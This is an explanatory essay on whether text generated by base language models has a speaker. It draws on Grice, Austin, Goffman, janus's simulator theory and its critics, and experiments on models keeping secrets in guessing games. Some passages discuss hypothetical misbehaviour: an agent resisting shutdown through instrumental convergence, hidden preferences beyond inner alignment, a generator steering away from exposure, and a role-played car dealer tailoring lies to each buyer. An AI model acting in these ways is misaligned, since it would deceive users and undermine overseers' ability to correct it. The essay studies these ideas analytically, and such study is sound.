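# Whether Text Continued by a Base Language Model Has a Speaker

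## What does a base model do, and what would make someone the speaker of its text?

A base language model is a neural network that developers have trained to predict text but have not trained further as an assistant. Given the opening of a news article, a recipe or a quarrel on a web forum, it produces a continuation, such as the rest of the article, the remaining steps or the next reply. Continuations are mostly grammatical and often informative, and they read as though someone had written them to tell somebody something. Philosophers of language use the word "speaker" for whoever tells, asks or promises something with words, whether written or spoken. Whether a continuation has a speaker, and who it would be, depends partly on how the model works and partly on what it takes to be a speaker.

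### Predicting and sampling

A base model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's GPT-4 splits into three tokens: "met", "aph" and "ysics". Training starts from a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour, have random values. At each step the network receives a stretch of text from a large corpus and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. After billions of such steps, the network gives "mat" a high probability after "The cat is on the", and it predicts legal prose and computer code about as well.

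The usual measure of error is log loss:

loss = −ln p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 on a token to which the network gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 on one to which it gave 0.01. Training lowers the average loss. Suppose that questions of a certain kind get the answer "yes" 70% of the time in the corpus and "no" 30% of the time. A network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on these answers. One that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss on each "no" is 4.61. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people wrote each word, regardless of which answer is correct.

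Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, note that textbooks contain deliberately wrong answers followed by an explanation of the mistake, and they found such passages in a public training corpus. They conclude that a base model given a multiple-choice question may continue with a wrong answer and a note on why it is wrong, because that is a good prediction of a textbook. A false sentence in a continuation is therefore not necessarily a failed attempt at a true one, which matters for anyone who wants to treat the continuation as somebody's statement.

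A small program generates text by running the trained network in a loop. Someone supplies an opening, called the prompt, and the network computes a probability for each possible next token. The program draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, often after increasing the probabilities of the likelier tokens, and appends it to the text. The longer text then goes back into the network. The parameters stay fixed, so the probabilities at each step depend only on the text so far.

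Suppose someone gives a base model the top of an old baking forum page. The title is "Starter smells like nail varnish remover", and in the first post, dated 14 March 2011, a user named marta_k asks whether a sourdough starter with that smell has to be thrown away. The prompt ends with the words "Posted by". The network first spreads its probability thinly over thousands of tokens that could begin a user name, and three draws give "old", "crust" and "52". A date comes next, and most of the probability is on 14 and 15 March, because replies on such pages tend to follow within a day. At the start of the reply, "It" might get 0.12, "No" 0.09 and "Throw" 0.01. "No" is drawn, and further draws complete the reply: "No, it's just hungry. Feed it twice a day and the smell will go." A line break and another "Posted by" are now very likely. The name marta_k is likely too, since people who ask for help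 often come back to say thanks, and the next draws produce a thank-you post under that name. A few posts later, the probability shifts to "Page 1 of 2", "Log in to reply" and a copyright line.

The model produced the advice, the thanks and the footer by the same procedure. It also processes the prompt and the continuation as one sequence of tokens, even though a person typed marta_k's question and nobody typed marta_k's thanks. A second run with the same probabilities but different random draws could have produced advice that began with "Throw" and went on to warn of mould.

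Base models can write the user's side of a conversation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives an example from a public collection of chatbot logs, in which a user asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT 4. After the chatbot answered, the user typed "What version are you". The base version of Mistral-Small-24B, instructed to continue as the user, instead produced "How can we make you the me?"

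### What counts as a base model in 2026

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "base model" only for networks that have been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the text of a huge corpus, but not trained further. The later training, called post-training, turns a base model into an assistant. Its two common steps, as Chan and colleagues describe them, are instruction tuning, which continues next-token prediction on pairs of a user's instruction and a good response, and preference tuning, which then raises the probability of responses that people preferred over ones they rejected.

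Instruction tuning bears directly on who speaks because it is the first stage in the usual training sequence to favour one voice over the others. Only the tokens of the response count towards the loss, whereas in pretraining every line of the baking page counts equally, including marta_k's lines and the footer.

That picture was clear until about 2023, but two things have since complicated it. The first is that web pages now contain a good deal of text that chatbots produced. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in two pretraining corpora. It never occurs in the Pile, a collection of some 383 billion tokens that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, and it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the later Dolma corpus. In the Tülu 3 mixture, a set of example dialogues for instruction tuning, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion. So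 chatbot text had entered pretraining data by the time of Dolma, but only in trace amounts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats the older OpenAI base model davinci-002 as the linguistic equivalent of "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic testing contaminated the supply. For more recent base models such as Llama or Mistral, nobody can rule out training on other models' output.

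The second change is deliberate. Many developers now add a "mid-training" stage between training on the web corpus and post-training, using less data of higher quality. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024 and notes that it has no agreed definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialised data, often code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text, with more of the general corpus. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models are trained on instruction data at this stage.

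Sources disagree on whether a model is still a base model after mid-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes mid-training as a step applied to a finished base model, while *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) counts it as part of making one. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 Base on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens in mid-training, then on long documents in a shorter final stage. The mid-training data includes instruction data and worked-out "thinking traces", some of which were generated by OpenAI's models. It also includes a sample of the Tülu 3 dialogues, in which Šekrst found the chatbot formula so common. Some models that their developers still call base models have therefore been trained on text that used to appear only in post-training.

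The effect can show in the model's output. Ettinger and colleagues tried mid-training on dialogues that contained the special markers chat software uses to open and close a turn. The resulting base model produced those markers in its own continuations so often that its score on a school mathematics test fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. They removed the markers and separated the messages with blank lines instead.

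Two projects go further. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts ordinary web documents into instruction-and-answer pairs, about 300 billion tokens in its larger experiment, and pretrains only on those pairs. *It's All Training* (2026) merges all the training stages into one. Its models learn from synthetic questions, reasoning and answers derived from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and they follow instructions without post-training. These models are trained only to predict text, but their corpus consists largely of exchanges in which somebody asks and somebody competent answers.

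It is therefore useful to define a base model by its training history, as a network that has learned to predict text and has had no further training to act as an assistant. Olmo 3 Base still fits this definition, though less clearly than davinci-002. The single-stage models are borderline cases, and a claim about whose voice a base model's text carries may be true of davinci-002 but false of them. Mid-training can also resemble instruction tuning by computing the loss on only one side of an exchange. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* includes records of a software agent at work in its training data and excludes the tools' replies from the loss.

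### What a speaker does

Someone can understand "Feed it twice a day and the smell will go" without knowing where it came from, because the conventions of English give the words a sentence meaning. Speaker meaning is what someone means by using the words on a particular occasion, and it can differ from sentence meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". The sentence means only that the man has not been convicted, but a person who says it usually means much more about his past and prospects.

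The British philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that speaker meaning is a matter of what the speaker intends. In the version that most discussions start from, a person means that p by an utterance if and only if the person produces it intending

1. that an audience come to believe p,
2. that the audience recognise this intention, and
3. that this recognition be part of the audience's reason for believing p.

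A driver who flashes her headlights to tell an oncoming driver that his lights are off satisfies all three conditions. He infers that she wants him to believe his lights are off, and he believes it because she would be unlikely to want that if it were false. The third condition excludes cases like Herod's. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intended her to believe that John was dead and to recognize that intention. But the head alone gave her enough reason to believe it, so Herod showed her that John was dead without meaning it in Grice's sense. Grice and others later revised the conditions and extended them beyond statements to cases such as requests, where the intended effect is that the audience do something.

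The baking forum example shows how demanding these conditions are. For someone to have meant that the starter was only hungry, they must have wanted a reader to believe it, partly because the reader recognized that intention. The user oldcrust52 fits this description but exists only in the text. The person who ran the program exists, but wanted to see a continuation and did not know what it would say. People disagree about whether the network has intentions towards readers.

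J. L. Austin, Grice's colleague at Oxford, started from the act instead. In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, he distinguished uttering meaningful words from the illocutionary act, which is what a person does in uttering them. "There is a bull in that field" may be a warning, a boast by the bull's owner or an answer in a quiz. Austin treated the effect on the hearer, such as fright, as a third thing. Illocutionary acts depend on accepted procedures and on the right person carrying them out, so a passer-by who breaks a bottle against a hull and shouts a name has not named the ship.

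Assertion is the illocutionary act that matters most here. To assert something is to put it forward as true and to answer for it, so others may ask how the asserter knows and may complain if it turns out false. Grice's test and Austin's can give different results. When a bank's computer sends a customer a letter that begins "We regret to inform you", perhaps no employee had an intention about that customer. The bank has still informed the customer of something and has to answer for it if the letter is wrong. A candidate for the speaker of a continuation might likewise have either the intentions or the standing to assert, but not both.

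In *Footing*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1979) doubted that "speaker" names a single role and divided it into three. The animator produces the words, by voice or by hand. The author chooses the words and the sentiments they express. The principal is the one whose position the words state and whom they commit. In a chat between friends, one person usually fills all three roles. When a press secretary reads out a statement on a new tariff, the secretary is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the government is the principal. If the tariff figure is wrong, journalists will probably hold the government responsible rather than the secretary or the speechwriter.

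Different people can fill these roles in ordinary talk too. In *Interactive Footing* (2007), the anthropologist Charles Goodwin analysed a dinner-table story in which a woman named Ann repeats a remark that her husband Don had made. Ann says the words, but the phrase is Don's, and she holds him accountable for it in the story. Goodwin concludes that both are speakers of the line, in quite different ways. Similarly, more than one party may have a claim to be the speaker of a model's continuation, and some of the roles may be vacant.

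Even the role of author is hard to assign in the baking thread. Goffman's author selects words because of the sentiments they express. Here, the network assigned probabilities to "No" and "Throw", and a random draw picked one without regard to the sentiment either expressed.

### The candidates

Five answers are available to the question of who speaks in a continuation.

- The simulated writer, the figure whom a reader would take to have written the text. For the advice on the starter this is oldcrust52. Marks and colleagues hold that predicting a forum thread requires simulating the participants, with their goals and styles, and that continuing a story requires a model of its implied author as well. They think it sensible to ascribe beliefs to such characters and riskier to ascribe them to the network. Simulator theory, which the pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022, also separates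 the characters in a text from the learned rule that carries the text forward.
- The network. It has a fair claim to be at least the animator, and some base models produce text in which the "I" gives the model's own name.
- The people who wrote the training text. Their habits fixed the probabilities, and they did mean things by their words, though none of them was writing to marta_k.
- The person who prompts the model or publishes the result. This candidate plainly has intentions and can plainly answer for a statement. A baker who puts the reply on a website as advice looks much like a principal, whoever or whatever composed it.
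- No one. On this answer the reply to marta_k has a sentence meaning and perhaps an animator, and the places of author and principal are empty.

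## Why does simulator theory say that nobody is behind the text?

*Simulators*, an essay janus published in 2022, makes the fullest case that no one is behind a continuation. janus had spent many hours with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, and had found that the usual words for AI systems did not fit it. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* recounts that earlier writers on AI had expected an agent, which pursues a built-in goal; a genie, which carries out orders; or an oracle, which answers questions. Depending on the prompt, GPT-3 could produce text in which somebody did any of these things or text in which nobody did. janus wanted a word for something that plays roles "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask", and settled on "simulator".

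### Laws and the things that obey them

When one student gets an exam question right and another gets it wrong, both are obeying the same laws of physics. We attribute the knowledge or ignorance to the students rather than to those laws.

janus uses this comparison to separate a trained network from what appears in its text. The network corresponds to the laws. The text so far corresponds to the state of the world, and each new token is one step of time. janus calls the rule that carries the text forward the simulator, and calls anything that takes shape in the text a simulacrum. Another of janus's comparisons is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns of cells, known as gliders, travel across the grid, but the rule itself does not travel anywhere.

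In the baking thread, oldcrust52 and marta_k are simulacra, and so is the forum software that seems to print the footer. If marta_k is told in a second run to throw the starter away, the same rule has carried a different text forward, and the network has not changed its opinion of sourdough. The essay comes closest to asking who speaks when janus objects, for this reason, to reports such as "GPT wrote a blog post claiming X", because they credit the network with the beliefs and intentions of whoever the post seems to come from.

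Simulacra also need not be copies of anyone. A law learned from examples applies to situations that never occurred, so the network can continue an invented forum thread with a baker who matches no baker in the corpus.

The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested something similar two years earlier, in a contribution to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. GPT-3 did not seem to him to have goals beyond completing text. It seemed more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or perhaps an engine that drives them, and in that case the agents might be the right things to assess for agency and consciousness. janus's view matches the engine image, because an engine, unlike a chameleon, has no interests of its own.

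The comparison with physics is imperfect, and janus warns that the conclusion about the students does not fully carry over, because laws and states play different roles in the two cases. A student's knowledge is in the student's brain, which is part of the physical state. But the baking thread contains no explanation of the smell before the reply to marta_k begins, so what oldcrust52 seems to know about yeast has to come from the network's parameters. Unlike a law of physics, the "law" here contains a good deal of knowledge about baking, and anyone who wants to credit the network with the advice could argue from that difference.

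### Two characters and one network

According to the orthogonality thesis, which writers on AI had long discussed, an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. janus adds the assumption that agents can in principle be predicted, and derives the "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, well or badly. The model's own power sets an upper limit on how capable these agents can be, but no lower limit.

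In a story about an auction, Vera has forged a landscape and wants it sold before anyone looks closely, while Tomas, the appraiser, wants to find out whether it is genuine. The network has to favour words that hurry the sale when it predicts Vera's lines and words that delay it when it predicts Tomas's. The story then reaches the words "Tomas turned the canvas over and saw", after which he may notice a modern staple or nothing at all.

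Suppose that in stories like this one the appraiser finds the flaw 60% of the time. A network that gives the discovery a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67 on this outcome. If it favoured Vera by giving the discovery only 0.3, its average loss would be 0.87, and training would push it back towards 0.6. Favouring Tomas by giving the discovery more than 0.6 would also raise the loss. Training for good prediction therefore doesn't push the network to share either character's wishes, even though it has to produce the words with which each pursues them.

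A reader may also sense an author who has been planning Vera's downfall since the first page. According to janus, this author is another simulacrum, with intentions that neither Vera nor Tomas shares. When the story ends, all three may disappear, and the network may go on to generate a copyright notice with its parameters unchanged.

The arithmetic rules out favouritism, but it doesn't rule out a wish to predict the story correctly. A network that cared only about that would have no favourite either.

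### The argument against a hidden role-player

janus attributes a view of this kind to the writer Gwern Branwen, who had said that anyone who uses GPT for long enough begins to see an agent that cares only about playing a lot of roles. On this view somebody does stand behind Vera and Tomas, as one actor might play both. janus replies in a section called "Roleplay sans player", and the main argument there turns on how such an agent would behave.

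An agent that valued correct prediction would have a reason to make text easier to predict. In the baking thread, it could have oldcrust52 repeat one short sentence, so that each next word would be almost certain. It would also have reasons to improve its own abilities and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Agents with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

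Pretraining gives a network no practice in any of this. The training program compares the network's probabilities with a token already in the corpus. It never samples a token from those probabilities, so training never includes the text that would have followed. For example, when the network predicts the second sentence of a reply in a real baking thread, its input contains the real first sentence, even if it had given a higher probability to a quite different one. The network therefore could not make the second sentence easier to predict by making its own version of the first more repetitive.

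janus concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to form preferences about the consequences of its output. To say that GPT wants to role-play is to suppose that a single role-player is present in every text and values role-playing for its own sake. That is an additional hypothesis, and janus had noticed no evidence for it. The section opens with the old story in which Napoleon asks Laplace why his book on the system of the world never mentions its author, and Laplace replies that he had no need of that hypothesis.

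janus would take the hypothesis more seriously for a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates pictures and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Here, training does sample the generator's output and evaluate it. janus mentions a generator of anime characters that always produced poses with the hands out of sight, because hands are hard to draw. A text generator trained this way might steer conversations away from topics that would expose it, and janus would be willing to call such a generator an agent that wants to role-play accurately.

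After talking to Branwen, janus reported that Branwen's view was closer to treating physics as an agent that minimises a quantity called free energy. The argument is aimed at a player with something to gain, and an agent in this sense need not have anything at stake in a scene. Still, janus thinks the idea may imply that good predictors have to learn some of the same machinery as agents.

A base model can look beyond the next word, so the argument should not rest on the popular claim that it looks no further. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why that claim is false. Predicting a move in the record of a chess game may require working out how the opponent will respond several moves later. In networks of the usual design, computations at later positions can also use the results of earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier computations to help predict later text.

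The same essay describes an informal experiment that compared four ordinary networks with four whose training removed this incentive. The change reduced performance only slightly at 117 million parameters, and the reduction grew with model size, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The experimenters had no figures to share and asked readers not to take the result as strong evidence.

Pretraining on human text rewards the network for preparing for a sentence but not for bringing it about, because the text already exists and the network's predictions can't change it. Pretraining is therefore "consequence-blind", in the essay's term. janus's argument depends only on this narrower claim.

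Even the narrower claim holds less well when the corpus includes model-generated text. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* objects to the idea of a "pure simulator" because GPT's output affects the internet, which is roughly the world its input comes from. Šekrst counted chatbot phrases in web text, and Olmo 3's training data includes generated reasoning, so models' output does return as training text.

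But the loop could train a wish for predictable text only if it rewarded the parameters that had made the corpus more predictable. Training rewards whatever predicts the corpus, regardless of how the corpus came about. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* also grants that GPT cannot yet perceive the effects of what it does. A developer might train such a wish by repeatedly selecting models for the effects of their output, but that would no longer be plain pretraining.

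### From "not trained to" to "does not"

janus states the theory with a condition. GPT is a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", which means, roughly, insofar as the network has come to do what its training objective rewards and has acquired no other aim along the way. Training cannot guarantee this. Imagine one network that only predicts, and another that predicts equally well but also has a preference that would affect its output only in situations the corpus never contained. Both have the same loss, so the loss gives training no reason to prefer the one without the extra preference. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the same warning, that a short-sighted training goal need not produce a short-sighted model.

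If "inner-aligned" means that a network does nothing except predict, then an inner-aligned network has no hidden role-player almost by definition, and the open question is whether GPT-3 or any other network is inner-aligned. janus left that question, and how to test it, for later. A note to the essay adds that a network that did form preferences about consequences might well care about something other than predicting text.

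So the argument from pretraining removes a reason for believing in a role-player, but it does not show that no role-player exists. How much this matters depends on how likely stray preferences were to begin with. janus treats the role-player as the hypothesis that needs evidence. That seems fair for a specific character who loves role-playing, but less obviously fair for the vaguer possibility that a very large network has picked up some preference.

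Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against a cruder form of the inference, that a system which predicts tokens is nothing more than a predictor. According to the essay, people predict the next sense datum at the same level that an AI predicts the next token. People still want things, so a predictive objective does not by itself rule out wants. The comparison gives janus's opponents little support, however, because people's actions affect what happens to them next. A child who touches a hot pan gets burned and learns from it, but pretraining on a finished corpus involves nothing comparable.

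A better reason for caution is that the network probably does some goal-directed computation on behalf of the characters it predicts. To predict Tomas well, it has to work out what a competent appraiser would do next, and to predict a strong chess player, it may have to look for good moves. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, many researchers think that the structures needed to predict answers to hard planning problems will themselves be far-sighted, especially if they come to represent the model's own situation. Whether this gives the network preferences of its own is partly an empirical question, and measuring base models' choices can address it more directly than reasoning about training can.

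The same essay reports that larger models often recognise, partway through a text, that a language model is generating it. The proposed explanation is that generated text drifts away from what people write, and a good predictor can detect the drift. In the comments, one reader reported the same experience with a larger model whose output they could not share. Another doubted the claim and asked for a reproducible demonstration, which nobody in the exchange supplied. Even if the effect is real, it does not show that someone is behind the text. A network that infers that a page probably comes from an AI can be expected to continue in the voice of an AI, and on janus's view that voice is another simulacrum.

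### Predictor, imitator or simulator

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the word "simulator". In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a writer can take more ability than being one. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply pairs of large primes and make a web page that lists each product followed by its factors. A network that reads the page from left to right sees the product first and would have to factor it to predict the factors.

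Predicting a person's slips in conversation is also harder than making them, because it takes detailed knowledge of that person. An actress with such knowledge could play the person, slips included, without being as error-prone herself. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks solved it by thinking as humans do.

The actress is someone behind the characters she plays, so if a base model resembles her, there is also someone behind Vera and Tomas. But Yudkowsky uses her to show how much a good predictor can know, and a network might have her knowledge of which slip comes next without anything like her decision to perform it.

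A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that its examples concern the training task, which is certainly prediction, while its title and last line describe the trained networks, and that the essay offers little to connect the two. The argument by janus needs the same connection to get from what pretraining rewards to a claim about what a network wants.

janus's own reply to Yudkowsky was that a predictor with a sampling loop is a simulator. On its own, the network only predicts. In the loop the text develops over time, and janus calls this simulation. Both words can therefore be correct, the one for the network and the other for what people do with it.

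Yet good prediction does not always produce a faithful simulation of a writer. A hash function turns a phrase into a string of characters from which, in practice, nobody can recover the phrase. Suppose that a web page gives a 64-character hash and then the phrase that produced it. The page's writer started with the phrase, but the network has to predict the hash before it has seen the phrase. The best it can do is give each of the sixteen possible characters a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 2.77 per character. A program that samples from the network therefore produces 64 random characters followed by an unrelated phrase. The page looks right, but the hash does not match the phrase, so a reader would be wrong to imagine a writer who computed one from the other.

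### Where the simulation happens

Oliver Habryka and Alex Turner also disputed *Simulators* in comments under janus's essay. A reader pointed to those comments after *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* said that nobody seemed to have disagreed with *Simulators* in nearly two years. Habryka thinks the core thesis is wrong. He takes a simulator to be something that predicts a system by learning how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly, and he sees nothing about training on log loss that makes a network especially likely to work this way inside.

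A network answering a difficult geography question probably does a lot of ordinary problem-solving and only some simulating of the person who wrote the answer. Human actors also do thinking that doesn't belong to the character, such as considering the period in which a film is set or noticing that a scene will be hard to perform. Habryka also blames the essay for bad forecasts, such as that models could never outdo people at various tasks because they only simulate human thought. Models have since outdone people at some of those tasks.

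Defenders of janus replied that Habryka was looking for the simulation in the wrong place. They argued that the text is the world that changes, and that sampling a token and appending it is one step of the simulation. The network supplies the rule for that step, however it works internally. On this reading, "GPT can simulate many different people" means that repeating this step can keep producing text like that of many different people. It does not mean that the network runs a small model of a person inside itself or models the world moment by moment.

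Habryka answered that almost any system with a loop would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, a game-playing program that steps through future positions to choose its moves. But AlphaZero learned to make moves that win. Given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, it could not be made to continue in Carlsen's style, while pretraining rewards a base model for continuing in somebody's style. So the word "simulator" still describes something distinctive about base models.

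The reply seems to describe the essay correctly, and janus has since written that readers who found controversial claims in the essay had mostly misunderstood it. But if "simulator" describes how a text grows, it doesn't describe the inside of the network, so it cannot show that there is no one inside. The comparison with physics then only illustrates the claim that nobody is behind the text. All the support for that claim has to come from the argument about pretraining, which depends on a condition about inner alignment.

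Turner makes a milder complaint, crediting janus with noticing how badly wrong earlier talk of agents and oracles was, but arguing that talk of "simulating stuff" often gives a false sense of understanding. As evidence against the simulator hypothesis, Turner also cites the finding that networks trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. An intelligent inner being that controlled most of the output would presumably remember the fact in both directions. But janus never posited such a being, so if anything the finding supports janus's view. It is weak evidence either way because, as another commenter pointed out, people who have learned what a foreign word means often struggle to produce the word from its meaning.

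### From no agent to no speaker

If the argument succeeds and a base model has no preferences about the effects of its output, then on Grice's account the network cannot mean anything by the advice to marta_k, because it does not intend any reader to believe that the starter is hungry. This would count against one of the five candidates.

Simulator theory does not settle whether the network could be a speaker in the sense that matters for assertion, because that depends on who has the standing to answer for a statement. A bank's computer that generates a letter to a customer has no wishes about the customer, but the bank still answers for the letter. A baker who publishes oldcrust52's reply may answer for it in the same way, whether or not there was an agent in the network.

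Someone can also agree with janus about the network and still think its text has many speakers. Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* quotes a description of GPT-3 as a statistical abstract of millions of minds, according to which "it is only us speaking" when GPT-3 speaks. Here "us" means the people who wrote the training text, and an argument about the network's wishes doesn't show that they aren't the speakers.

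In the essay, janus attributes agency to the simulacra rather than to the network, and holds that some simulacra have goals, make plans and can be persuaded. On this view, oldcrust52 may be somebody, at least while the thread continues, even though there is nobody behind it.

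## Is the model playing a part, and whose?

People who use language models often describe them in theatrical terms, but it is hard to see what a role could be if janus is right that nobody plays it. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) try to keep the talk of roles while agreeing that there is no actor with aims of its own. Their examples are mostly conversations with chatbots, but they say their focus is the base model, before any fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

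A base model needs only a script to hold a conversation. Before the user's first message, a program inserts hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, with a name and a colon in front of each line. The model continues the script, and the program strips out the names, so the user sees only a reply. The most plausible next line is something such an assistant would say. But the description is short, and the conversation soon reaches situations it doesn't cover. A user who turns the conversation to a love triangle may start to get replies like those of a rejected lover, a familiar character in the training text.

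### One part, or many at once

In the simpler of Shanahan and colleagues' two pictures, the model plays a single character. They can then describe the character as believing or wanting things, as janus does, to explain the text and predict how it will continue. Suppose a model's training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and the model names France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. They deny that the model believes this. In their view, it is playing a helpful and knowledgeable person, and such a person would have believed it in 2018.

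The picture also helps them distinguish kinds of false statements. A made-up detail, such as the title of a book that doesn't exist, tends to change each time the user regenerates the reply, while an outdated fact tends to stay the same. A lie may also stay the same, but a competent liar has to adjust it to what each listener knows. In their example, someone prompts a base model to play a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage, so the dealer should lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A person who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the lies by comparing the dealer's answers.

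The comparison fails here because an actor in a scripted play has studied the part before the performance. When the reply to marta_k has got only as far as "No, it's", the text fits a retired baker, a microbiology student or a teenager repeating something from a video. Shanahan and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre. In their second picture, the model maintains a "superposition" of simulacra, which they define as a distribution over all the simulacra that fit the text so far. The word comes from quantum physics, but the definition needs only ordinary probability, with a weight for each possible writer that changes as the text grows. This picture applies to whatever the text has left open, such as whether the person giving the advice has ever baked a loaf.

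### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and the chatbot replies that it has one. It then answers that the object is not alive, fits in one hand and belongs in a kitchen. The person gives up and asks what it was, and the chatbot answers "a corkscrew".

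The person now regenerates the last reply. The program goes back to the text just before "a corkscrew" and draws again, and this time the answer is "a whisk". A whisk fits all the earlier answers as well as a corkscrew does. If the chatbot had chosen a corkscrew at the start, it would have named a corkscrew both times. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it never settled on an object. It produced each answer to fit the previous ones, and each answer narrowed the set of objects it could name at the end.

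They describe the case without reporting measurements, but others have since run versions of it. Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built one for physics students with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game the object was man-made, the model answered "yes" to "Is it relatively small?", and the player eventually reached a lamp. Tufino then resampled the answer to the size question 16 times and got "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. When the game continued from one of the "no" answers, the object was not fixed in place, transported people and had four wheels, and the player reached a car. The change in the size answer proves little by itself, because someone thinking of a particular lamp might also waver over whether it is "relatively small", but that person would not agree that it transports people.

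Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why the model cannot have silently made a choice that differs from game to game, kept it hidden between turns and then lost track of it. The network works only from the text so far, so it is in the same state in any two games whose text matches up to the point where the model confirms its choice. It therefore cannot have a lamp in mind in one game and a car in the other.

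The network could still settle on the same object whenever it reads the same text. *There is no one there*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment by Gunnar Zarncke that tests this with numbers. The program always took the most likely token, so that the output would not vary by chance. A model from the French company Mistral wrote that it had secretly chosen a whole number between 1 and 100. Its answer to one question put the number above 50, but when a different question was asked from the same point in the conversation, its answer put the number at 50 or below. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same kind of result. A commenter pointed out that commercial systems are not perfectly repeatable even at this setting, but the essay's author had checked that Mistral's was.

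Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, ran a larger test in which models hosted games of Hangman. The host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns the experimenters split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A consistent host would confirm the word it revealed in the first branch and reject the rest. Two sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 did this in only 2% to 12% of games.

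Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a system that sees only the public conversation cannot keep to one secret word while the transcript leaves open what the word is. But the proof works only if the secret can differ between games with the same transcript. A program that always chose "galaxy" could answer every guess consistently without any memory. Shkolnikov's argument has the same gap, and it takes experiments to show that real models don't work like this program.

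### When a choice lasts

Models keep a choice once it is written down. Shkolnikov showed two models released in 2026, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly. When asked later which they had chosen, they spread their answers over all ten. When the hidden instructions named a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov let a model draw a choice and left it in the text, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of cases.

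This changes how to read *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), which treats a model's answers at different points in a guessing game as readings of its belief about the secret and reports that the belief drifts. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift in games where nothing had fixed a choice, but it almost vanished once the text contained one. The model probably had no belief about the secret in the games without a fixed choice.

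Many newer chatbots write private notes before they reply and can record a secret in them. When Baldelli and colleagues kept these notes from turn to turn, the same four models were consistent in 82% to 98% of Hangman games. Ordinary chat programs usually discard the notes after each reply. In a demonstration with Google's Gemini 3, the summary of the model's reasoning gave GALAXY as the word. One turn later, when the player asked whether the word had an A, the model reasoned from the word JUNGLE and answered no.

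All these tests used post-trained models. Shkolnikov's point about the network's state applies equally to a base model. A base model's prompt can also state the secret. If a story opens with "Ada thought of a lamp" and Ben then starts asking questions, Ada's answers will probably fit a lamp.

The writer implied by a model's text likewise need not be settled before the model generates it. A person who types "I've kept mine going since 1998" already had a sourdough starter, or had at least made up a lie about one, before typing the sentence. Nothing like that need exist before the model samples its words. From the same opening words, one run may give oldcrust52 a starter from 1998, and another a first loaf last month. Once "1998" is on the page, later posts will mostly be consistent with it. Only the words already on the page determine anything about the writer, and early in a reply they may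 not determine much.

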